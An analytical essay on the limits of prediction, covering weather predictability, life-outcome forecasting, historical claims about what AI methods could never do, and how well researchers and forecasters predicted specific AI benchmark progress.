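In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may have a finite horizon. Small features such as clouds change faster than large storms, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to larger features. Suppose that an error takes 5 days to spread from storms of one size to storms twice as large, and that each step among smaller features takes 63% as long as the next step up. This is the ratio that a standard theory of turbulence gives. Even an error that starts in infinitely small features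 then reaches the large storms within

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Instruments that remove errors from the four largest steps allow a forecast of 11.4 days. Removing errors from the next four steps, which requires measuring features 16 times smaller, adds only 1.8 days.

The argument depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided among features of different sizes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that Lorenz's model allows unlimited prediction if small features have little enough energy, but that it is unclear how closely such simplified models match the real atmosphere.

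The familiar two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model.

### Estimating the horizon with simulations

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with a detailed model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They started groups of ten simulations on six dates, three in winter and three in summer. In one set, the starting points differed by about the uncertainty in present measurements. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large. They recorded how long the simulations in each group took to become as different from one another as the weather on randomly chosen days.

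This took 10 to 12 days with realistic errors and 14 to 15 days with the smaller ones. The results closely fitted the equation

dε/d*t* = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum. The rate *a* describes the growth of existing errors in large weather systems, and *b* describes the error that keeps spreading up from small processes such as thunderstorms. When ε is zero, the error still grows at rate *b*, so even a perfect start does not give an unlimited forecast. According to the fitted equation, reducing the initial error further would add only hours or perhaps minutes.

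The limit is much shorter for small features, at under three days for those less than 200 km across. A US model with a finer grid showed similar error growth, although Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of ten-day simulations. These results all depend on the simulations representing error growth correctly. If real thunderstorms spread errors faster than simulated ones, the true limit is shorter.

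### Progress towards the horizon

By 2019, useful forecasts of large weather patterns reached about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. If this pace of one day per decade continued, forecasters would take 30 to 50 years to gain the 3 to 5 days that Zhang and colleagues think remain. Halving the error in the starting conditions of today's forecasts would add about two days.

How much weather forecasts have improved recently depends on the measure. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found no clear recent increase in how many days ahead forecasts of large-scale patterns keep an 80% correlation with what happens. But the error of six-day forecasts was the lowest yet. In *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, ECMWF describes that year's improvement in skill as the largest in over a decade.

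Machine learning has also sped up progress in weather forecasting. ECMWF reported in 2026 that its physics-based forecasts of temperature near the ground had improved by about 1% a year, and that its machine-learned system, AIFS, added another 10–15%. For this one variable, the gain from the new method equalled roughly a decade of earlier progress.

A forecaster has to learn about the horizon from physics, because it cannot be inferred from the historical relation between compute and error. Thompson and colleagues found an improvement of a third of a degree Fahrenheit per tenfold increase in compute. If that continued, the US weather service's error three days ahead would fall from 3.0 degrees in 2017 to zero after nine more tenfold increases. This would happen around 2070 if the service's compute kept growing by 48% a year, as it had since 1956. But the error cannot reach zero, because measurements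 are never perfect and their errors grow.

### Can machine-learned models see beyond two weeks?

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, to look for starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts. They began with the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 dates and times in 2020.

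Adjusting the starting conditions reduced the average forecast error at ten days by 86% and improved every forecast. For 61 dates, starting conditions fitted to 32 days of later weather produced forecasts that stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days and remained detectably better than the original forecasts for 33.

| How researchers estimated the horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearly identical starts in ECMWF's model, middle latitudes | 14–15 days |
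| Nearly identical starts in models that simulate storm clouds directly, middle latitudes | about 17 days |
| The same kind of experiment, tropics | over 20 days |
| Averages over many forecasts | about 23 days |
| GraphCast starts fitted to the later weather | 27.5 days useful, 33 days detectable |

Nobody could have produced the last result as a real forecast, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the starting conditions. They acknowledge this, and describe the result as proof that such starting conditions exist. They also define the limit differently, as the time after which adjusting the starting conditions no longer reduces the error, whereas earlier studies examined how quickly two nearly identical atmospheres diverge.

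The adjustment may also compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model. Its error four days ahead fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may explain some of the gap. In their earlier study of a single heatwave, the improvement had carried over almost fully, so the larger sample weakened the evidence that the adjustment does more than offset GraphCast's mistakes.

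The adjustments might also exploit quirks of the neural network, much as tiny changes to a photograph can make a program mislabel it. Vonich and Hakim think this unlikely because the average adjustment has a physically sensible pattern, stronger air circulation in the tropics. They also had far fewer starting values to adjust than target values to match, about 1.6% as many for the longest target. These are good reasons to think that part of the correction is real, but they do not establish how much.

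Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought. In GraphCast, tiny errors do not grow rapidly at first, and the two propose that the real atmosphere may behave similarly at large scales. But GraphCast forecasts that start from nearly identical conditions still drift apart, with errors doubling about once a day. At that rate, better measurements alone could extend a forecast by ten days only if they made the initial errors about a thousand times smaller.

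### Why the models miss the butterfly effect

Other experiments give reason to doubt that machine-learned models can settle the question. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. This system has the butterfly effect in Lorenz's sense, meaning that smaller errors grow faster. The researchers trained twelve neural networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail.

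A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but missed the butterfly effect. A network trained on the full data reproduced something like the effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The first network missed the effect because of its training data, so its failure was not evidence that the system being forecast lacked the effect. Real weather models are also trained on data that leave out small, fast processes.

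Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. Small errors grew much faster in the version with one-hour steps, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version runs 24 times as often and can accumulate more of its own mistakes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also miss the rapid early growth of very small errors.

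These findings make GraphCast's behaviour weaker evidence of how the atmosphere behaves, but they do not prove that two weeks is the limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call for theories of predictability to be re-examined, since the conventional estimates also rely on imperfect simulations. The case for a horizon near two weeks remains stronger for forecasts that start from real measurements, though the exact length of that horizon is uncertain.

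The same research provides an example of a much less reliable limit. An earlier estimate put the records needed to forecast weather from past data alone at about 10³⁰ years, but current models learn from about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, so it applied only to that method and not to forecasting in general. Neural networks can learn general patterns from days that are quite different.

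### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested whether researchers could predict outcomes in the lives of American teenagers. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 families since their children were born, between about 1998 and 2000. Teams received information collected from birth to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) counts 160 teams.

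The organisers, Matthew Salganik and colleagues, scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the score is based on squared error, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child or family at age 9, did almost as well as the best entries.

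The teams also made similar errors on the same families, which *Predictability of Complex Systems* takes as a sign of an intrinsic limit that new algorithms cannot remove. The similarity is weaker evidence of such a limit than the paper takes it to be. All the teams had the same inputs, so they would have made similar errors if the survey had missed something important. They also had thousands of variables but only about two thousand families to learn from, so a larger study might have allowed better predictions from the same questions.

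Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) separates the error that comes from learning with limited data from irreducible error, which it traces to three sources. Some events happen after the last measurement, such as an accident at age 12. Other facts were already true at age 9, but the survey never asked about them. The survey also recorded some facts too coarsely, for example by putting very different situations in one category.

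A better survey at age 9 could remove every limit except the one set by later events, and even some of those events might have had earlier signs. The interviews show how each source of error can arise, but not how much it contributes to the total. The Challenge therefore established how little researchers could predict from one large survey with the methods of 2017, but not how accurate predictions of life outcomes could become.

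### Why hardness proofs did not forecast progress

Computer scientists have proved that some tasks become extremely hard as they grow. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for a version of chess played on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. In the worst case, the time any program needs to determine who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for checkers in 1984.

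Schaeffer and colleagues solved ordinary checkers despite Robson's proof. The proof describes how the work grows with the size of the board, but an ordinary board always has 64 squares, so the proof puts no useful bound on the time needed to solve that game. Chess programs became far stronger than people without solving chess, because a program only has to choose better moves than its opponent in the positions that arise, not the perfect move in every possible position.

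In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved a similar result for a simplified model of protein folding. The model treats a protein as a chain of beads on a grid, some water-avoiding and some not, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding beads. Finding that fold is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can find it for every possible chain.

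Natural proteins, however, differ from arbitrary chains because evolution has favoured ones that fold reliably, often within seconds or less. AlphaFold could learn from related proteins and known structures, and it did not have to prove that its answer was the best possible fold. Under the same assumption, the hardness proof still rules out a fast program that is exactly right for every chain in the simplified model.

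## Limits claimed for a method

A claim that one kind of system cannot get past some point on a task is narrower than a hardness proof, which applies to every program. Even if the claim is true, another kind of system might get past that point. People have made such claims since the early years of AI, and several are now famous mistakes. In most of these cases, the original argument was at least partly right, but people wrongly applied it to systems it did not cover.

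### The perceptron and exclusive-or

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks can compute.

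The best-known function that perceptrons cannot compute is exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, a perceptron would have to meet four conditions.

| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

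Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* cannot be negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more training cannot help.

An extra layer removes the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, and another whether both are. A third unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is above 0.5.

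Minsky and Papert also proved more general theorems, which still hold, about perceptrons with a first layer of fixed detectors that each receive part of the input. Such a perceptron can determine whether an odd number of inputs are on, which extends exclusive-or to many inputs, only if at least one detector is connected to all of them.

Minsky and Papert had no proof that networks with several trainable layers were similarly limited, only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this phrase part of the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, since Minsky and Papert labelled the claim as intuition and described testing it as an important research problem. Papert (1988) later wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this".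 He also admitted that the book had been misleading.

According to *Chapter 9*, a university course text, this reading of the book led researchers to abandon neural networks almost completely for over a decade. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the reading prevailed because symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules, was becoming established and gaining control of resources. The mathematics left researchers more room for interpretation than the official history suggests.

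The pessimists had one good reason for doubt, which was that in 1969 researchers had no widely known, practical way to train the layers between input and output. Backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how to change each weight, became popular only in 1986. But this obstacle depended on the state of research, which could change at any time, whereas the theorem would remain true whatever researchers learned.

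### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation in its early years, thought the field's goal was impossible. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have a different word for each. Readers choose the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

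Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation. Weaver had proposed settling the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know things the text leaves out. The story doesn't give the size of a toy box, a writing pen or a playpen, and without the sizes the sentence stays ambiguous.

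His colleagues usually suggested giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he considered a fantasy because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

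Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the number of problems already solved. In his example, a Russian sentence of twenty words, twelve or thirteen of them ambiguous, has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that leaves only four words ambiguous, with three meanings each, cuts these to 3⁴, or 81. It has eliminated more than 99% of the combinations but resolved only about two thirds of the ambiguous words, and those that remain are the hard ones. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain impossible.

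Bar-Hillel concluded that anyone who promised translations of human quality would have to employ a human editor, and for decades this was sound advice to engineers. His demonstration was an appendix to a longer report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), in which he considered good translation by people and machines together attainable in the near future. Oettinger (1963), who also worked on automatic translation, broadly agreed with his critique. But Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, claiming that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

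Current language models usually interpret sentences like the one about the pen correctly. Researchers have studied a similar problem using Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "Mary saw a dog in the window and wanted it", "it" is probably the dog, but if "wanted" is changed to "smashed", "it" is the window. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues report that language models had scored above 90% on the original set by 2019, but the researchers doubt that this demonstrates general common sense.

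Bar-Hillel was right that a translation program needs knowledge of the world that the surrounding text doesn't supply. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to write down this knowledge and the rules for using it. Language models acquire much of it by learning to predict words in enormous amounts of other text. His claim that there will always be some sentences a machine can't translate correctly is harder to test, because a machine that handles every example people have thought of may still fail on others.

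### Dreyfus on chess

In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the best-known critic of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he divided intelligent activities into four kinds and judged how far digital computers could go in each.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | programmable |
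| Simple formal | noughts and crosses, checkers | programmable |
| Complex formal | chess, Go | only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | using natural language, recognising distorted patterns | intractable |

His argument about chess began with the number of possible continuations, which grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead. A program therefore has to ignore most moves, but no one had found rules for doing so that did not also discard good ones. Human players, he argued, first "zero in" on a promising part of the board and only then work through specific moves. He thought digital computers could not have the sense of the whole position that guides these players. For chess, he generally treated this as a practical limit, since a computer could in principle calculate the entire game.

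In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one particular chess program in 1960, and that no chess program could yet play "even amateur chess". People often remember a cruder claim. *MacHack Attack*, for example, has him asserting that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. The claim about amateur chess was doubtful even in 1965, because a program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. The programmer Richard Greenblatt also recalled, in an interview quoted in the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, that Dreyfus had said computers would never be any good at chess. Greenblatt challenged him to play the program MacHack in 1967, and the program won.

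Later events contradicted what Dreyfus had written about the future, though that defeat had not. In the 1972 text reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he wrote that MacHack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", and that further significant progress in AI was "extremely unlikely". His evidence included MacHack's loss of all its tournament games for two years. In February 1977 another program, Chess 4.5, won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs. It examined about 3 million positions where a master would consider fewer than a hundred.

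Dreyfus responded in 1979 by accepting that a world champion program was possible in principle. But programs then looked six or seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and he still doubted that they could look much further. Each extra move multiplies the work, so he expected little improvement without better rules for choosing moves.

He did not account for computers also improving exponentially. If an extra move of search requires about six times the speed, as in the estimate Grace cites, and speed grows by 38% a year, as Thompson and colleagues found for chess programs, then programs gain a move about every five and a half years. They would have gained three or four moves over the twenty years from 1977 to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. In the early results with Belle, each extra move raised the program's rating by as much as 200 Elo points.

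Dreyfus described well how human and computer play differed, but he wrongly concluded that a program could not match people if it played differently. Later programs also came closer to his description of how people play. AlphaGo's neural networks pick out promising moves before the program searches through continuations. These networks run on digital computers, although Dreyfus had thought in 1965 that significant progress in such games would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort".

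### Dreyfus on programs built from rules

Dreyfus had more success in predicting the limits of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. One of the most impressive was MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis. Under a typical rule, if the sample came from the blood, the bacteria looked a certain way under the microscope and the patient had weakened defences, there was moderate evidence for a particular species. In 90% of the test cases, most of the judges considered its decisions the same as their own or just as good.

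Dreyfus accepted this result and explained why it was possible. Diagnosing an infection from a fixed list of findings is like a game, because the designers can decide in advance which facts matter, which they can't do in ordinary life. His 1965 example was betting on horses. A program can use a horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody could list every such possibility, and a program that checked each one would never finish. Expert systems were brittle in this way, doing well on the cases their designers had foreseen and failing on others that a person would find easy.

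Some supporters of symbolic AI saw the same problem. Douglas Lenat warned that rules designed for one narrow task do better in the short run but leave a program "painted into a corner" when its builders try to extend it. His solution was Cyc, a ten-year project begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge, and he gave it a 60% chance of success. Dreyfus predicted in 1992 that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules would very probably end by the close of the century. Work on Cyc continued, but the systems that can now answer questions about ordinary texts learned to do so from examples.

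In 1965 Dreyfus wrote about what digital computers could do, but by 1992 he had narrowed his target to programs built from facts and rules. He excluded neural networks, even those run on ordinary computers, and acknowledged that nobody had proved that the symbolic approach must fail. The narrower claim has held up much better, but it was also safer to make, because he had by then seen decades of disappointing results and a promising alternative.

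He still overestimated the advantage that experience would give people over programs. In 1979 he expected some experts to continue to outperform even the most sophisticated programs in every field where expertise depends on experience. Chess is such a field, and no human player can now beat the best programs.

### Reading limits off current systems

Economists later repeated the assumption about hand-written rules. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes a 2013 paper in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to specify procedures or rules. A year earlier, a neural network had won the ImageNet competition without anyone specifying rules for recognising a dog. When such networks became common, other economists began to describe AI as a technology for making predictions. Shortly afterwards,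 AI started writing programs and generating images.

Erdil's explanation is that forecasters imagine future AI as a better version of the AI they know. He thinks trend extrapolation often works for tasks that systems can already do to some degree, but not for tasks where they score close to zero. For those tasks, he starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do them with limited computation and experience. This argument is a good reply to the claim that no machine could ever do what people do. It is much less help in judging a claim about the limits of one method because, as Erdil says, researchers may still lack the right algorithm.

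Many people took language models' low scores on ARC-AGI as evidence that the models could only repeat patterns from their training data. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising solutions helps little. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

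In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on puzzles that ARC Prize had kept unpublished, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. Its training data included some of the public puzzles. ARC Prize called the result a genuine advance but not general intelligence, and argued that making GPT-4 larger would not have been enough to achieve it. Unlike GPT-4, o3 was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

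The sceptics' claim therefore holds if "language model" means a system like GPT-4, but not if it includes o3. Under either definition, extrapolating from the earlier gain of five points in four years would have given a forecast of about 6% by the end of 2024, which was far too low. Scores also rose quickly on a harder second version of the test. Models scored in the low single digits when ARC Prize released it in March 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 54% by December. People who inferred a lasting limit from low scores had assumed that developers would keep building the same kind of model and using it in the same way.

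### A weakness that the ratings missed

The opposite mistake is to overlook a real limit. By 2022 Go programs had been stronger than any human for years, and nothing in their ratings suggested a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

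Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo fails to recognise the danger until it is too late. A strong amateur on the research team learned the trick and used it to win without a computer's help. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, in which KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo.

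KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself, which rarely included this kind of play. Training it on such positions made the original attack much less effective. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. They found that newly trained attackers could still beat systems using any of the three.

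A Go program's strength against normal opponents is therefore poor evidence of its reliability against someone looking for a weakness, even if its rating forecasts tournament results very well. The researchers tested only a few defences, so their results do not rule out a Go program that is secure against unusual play.

### Judging a claimed limit

A forecaster can test a claimed limit by looking for the smallest change to the system that would defeat the argument. For exclusive-or, that change is one more layer in the network. For Bar-Hillel's sentence, it is a program that acquires its knowledge instead of receiving it from a programmer. For Dreyfus's argument about looking ahead in chess, it is a faster computer. All of these changes were conceivable at the time. Dreyfus's 1965 paper describes a checkers program that learned, and a pattern recogniser that generated and evaluated its own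 tests. Nobody could have known that learning would work so well for language, but the possibility was a reason not to rule out every "imaginable" program.

The evidence for a claimed limit also matters. Minsky and Papert could show why every perceptron of a certain kind must fail, so their conclusion did not depend on how hard anyone had tried. Dreyfus explained why rules written in advance would fail in open-ended situations, and his explanation held up well for programs that relied on such rules. His evidence for MacHack's "saturation" was little more than two years of lost games, no better than the evidence for other forecasts based on a plateau. An explanation can also be wrong, or fail to establish the conclusion, as his account of human chess players did, but others can at least check it before the next system arrives.

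Defenders of such claims can reply that people remember the claims that failed better than those that held. Examples of the latter are easy to find in the same sources. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, said that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Anyone who doubted these forecasts was right.

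Claims that a method can never do something also look less reliable than they are, because one success is enough to refute such a claim, but without a proof, no number of failures can conclusively confirm it. A list of settled claims will therefore contain many refuted ones and few confirmed ones, even if most of the claims still open are true. Nobody has compiled a full list of claimed limits, including those that held, so the famous refuted claims do not show how often such claims are wrong.

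## How well experts and forecasters predicted specific tasks

Forecasts recorded in advance with a date and a probability are a fairer sample than famous claims, because others can score both the hits and the misses. Such records exist for narrow AI tasks from 2016 onwards, but most cover only a few tests over a year or two.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as winning at StarCraft, folding laundry and writing a school essay. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year by choosing to.

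In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared the median answers with what had happened. It used the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey, because the definition of "feasible" allows a year for the work. It judged that AI systems had done 10 of the 32 tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9, so their forecast of the overall pace was almost exactly right.

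Rethink Priorities calculated a Brier score of 0.21 after rounding each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, with forecasts below 10% rounded up to 10%. The following breakdown uses the published medians.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

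The researchers' squared errors add up to 6.80 across the 32 tasks, an average (Brier score) of 0.21, where lower is better. Giving every task a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and giving every task 28%, the researchers' average forecast, would have scored 0.22. The researchers had some idea which tasks would come first, since AI systems did half of the tasks rated at 50% or more and a quarter of the others. But most of the error comes from six tasks that AI systems did even though the researchers thought them unlikely, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. The low probabilities for those six offset almost all of the improvement from ranking the other tasks well.

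Rethink Priorities argues that rounding down is unfair to the researchers, but rounding makes little difference here. The score is still about 0.22 if linear interpolation between the dated probabilities is used to estimate the values at five and a half years.

The analysis also moved all the dates to test whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Making every task take 1.5 times as long raised the score to 0.26, and dividing the times by 1.5 raised it to 0.29. Applying the same rounding to the medians in the published table gives smaller differences, with scores of 0.24 and 0.25. The original dates do best either way, but chance typically moves an average over 32 tasks by about 0.05. The tasks were also not independent, because one advance in language models could settle several of them at once.

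The score also depends on what counts as success. Rethink Priorities first reported 0.19, then changed two rulings after readers objected. It ruled that no program had beaten the best StarCraft players, which left the score unchanged because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. It also ruled that ChatGPT could explain a game program's moves to a layman, which raised the score to 0.21. Two more rulings like the second would have given the researchers a worse score than someone who always forecasts 50%.

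Several tasks could have been judged differently. One reader argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released just too late to count, could write a good enough school essay. The analysis counted transcription as done, but *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (AI Impacts, 2016) requires a system to match a typical person "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment". A reader who tried OpenAI's Whisper on such a recording thought it did worse than a typical person would. Rethink Priorities itself put the number of completed tasks anywhere between 7 and 15.

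According to the analysis, text generation and coding advanced faster than the researchers had expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Some of the slowness may only reflect a lack of interest, because the researchers forecast what laboratories could do, while the analysis could score only what laboratories had published. For example, the researchers gave a 90% chance that within six years a program would beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. No program had done so, but probably no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

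AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. By Rethink Priorities' rough reading, the median time until a 50% chance of a computer-written top-40 song fell from 10 years to about 5, and the time for good answers to open-ended factual questions fell from 10 years to about 3. Six years had passed, so the forecast dates barely changed, from 2026 to about 2027 for the song and from 2026 to about 2025 for the questions. A reader who had been working on a similar analysis judged the new round much more harshly, because respondents still placed several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do a few months later, and at least one that a program had clearly done already. The reader suspected that the first survey's respondents had been right partly by luck.

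### Extrapolating Atari scores

Brundage, who had adjusted AlphaGo's results for hardware, also published and scored his own forecasts. His most quantitative forecasts were about programs that learn to play about 50 Atari video games. Random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, and a program's overall result is usually its median score across all the games.

At the start of 2017 the best median score was about 150%, or 250% for programs tuned separately to each game. Brundage extended the trend on a graph by eye and gave an 80% chance that the best median at the end of the year would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance of between 400% and 500%. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, within both ranges. A third forecast, for the mean score, also came true.

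Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reports a Brier score of 0.22 for the whole set. This includes one forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it the score for the remaining eleven is 0.21. The three Atari extrapolations average 0.12. The other eight, which he based on things like conversations with experts and a sense of which research areas were popular, average 0.25. Brundage reasonably concluded that he did best where he could extend a measured trend, although three successes that all depend on one set of games are weak evidence for this.

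Ape-X used far more compute than earlier programs, and the best system with resources comparable to those of 2016 reached only 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped Brundage judge the results, thought that none of the three forecasts would have come true at equal compute. If so, the score for all eleven forecasts would have been 0.30. Brundage had forecast the published record, which rose partly because researchers used more machines, so his trend line is weak evidence of how much the methods improved.

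All four of his wrong forecasts overestimated progress. For example, he gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved during 2017. He did not know the field well and relied on an optimistic expert. The errors all ran in this direction partly because of how he set the questions. A forecast that a program will become "superhuman" at some game has no upper limit, so it can be wrong only by being too optimistic.

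### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would have on four tests at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central estimates.

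| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice examinations in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with pictures altered to mislead the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU, two of the four tests, fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. If the ranges had been right and the tests independent, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. But the same advances in language models improved both scores, so the two misses are closer to one surprise than two.

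Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, considers whether the forecasters in his contest were simply bad at predicting AI progress. The average payout was only about $80 per test, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and the score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had entered the contest, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contest's forecasters did, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse.

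The MATH score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. Extrapolation would not have helped much in 2021, because people had tried only a few models on the test and all of them had scored close to zero.

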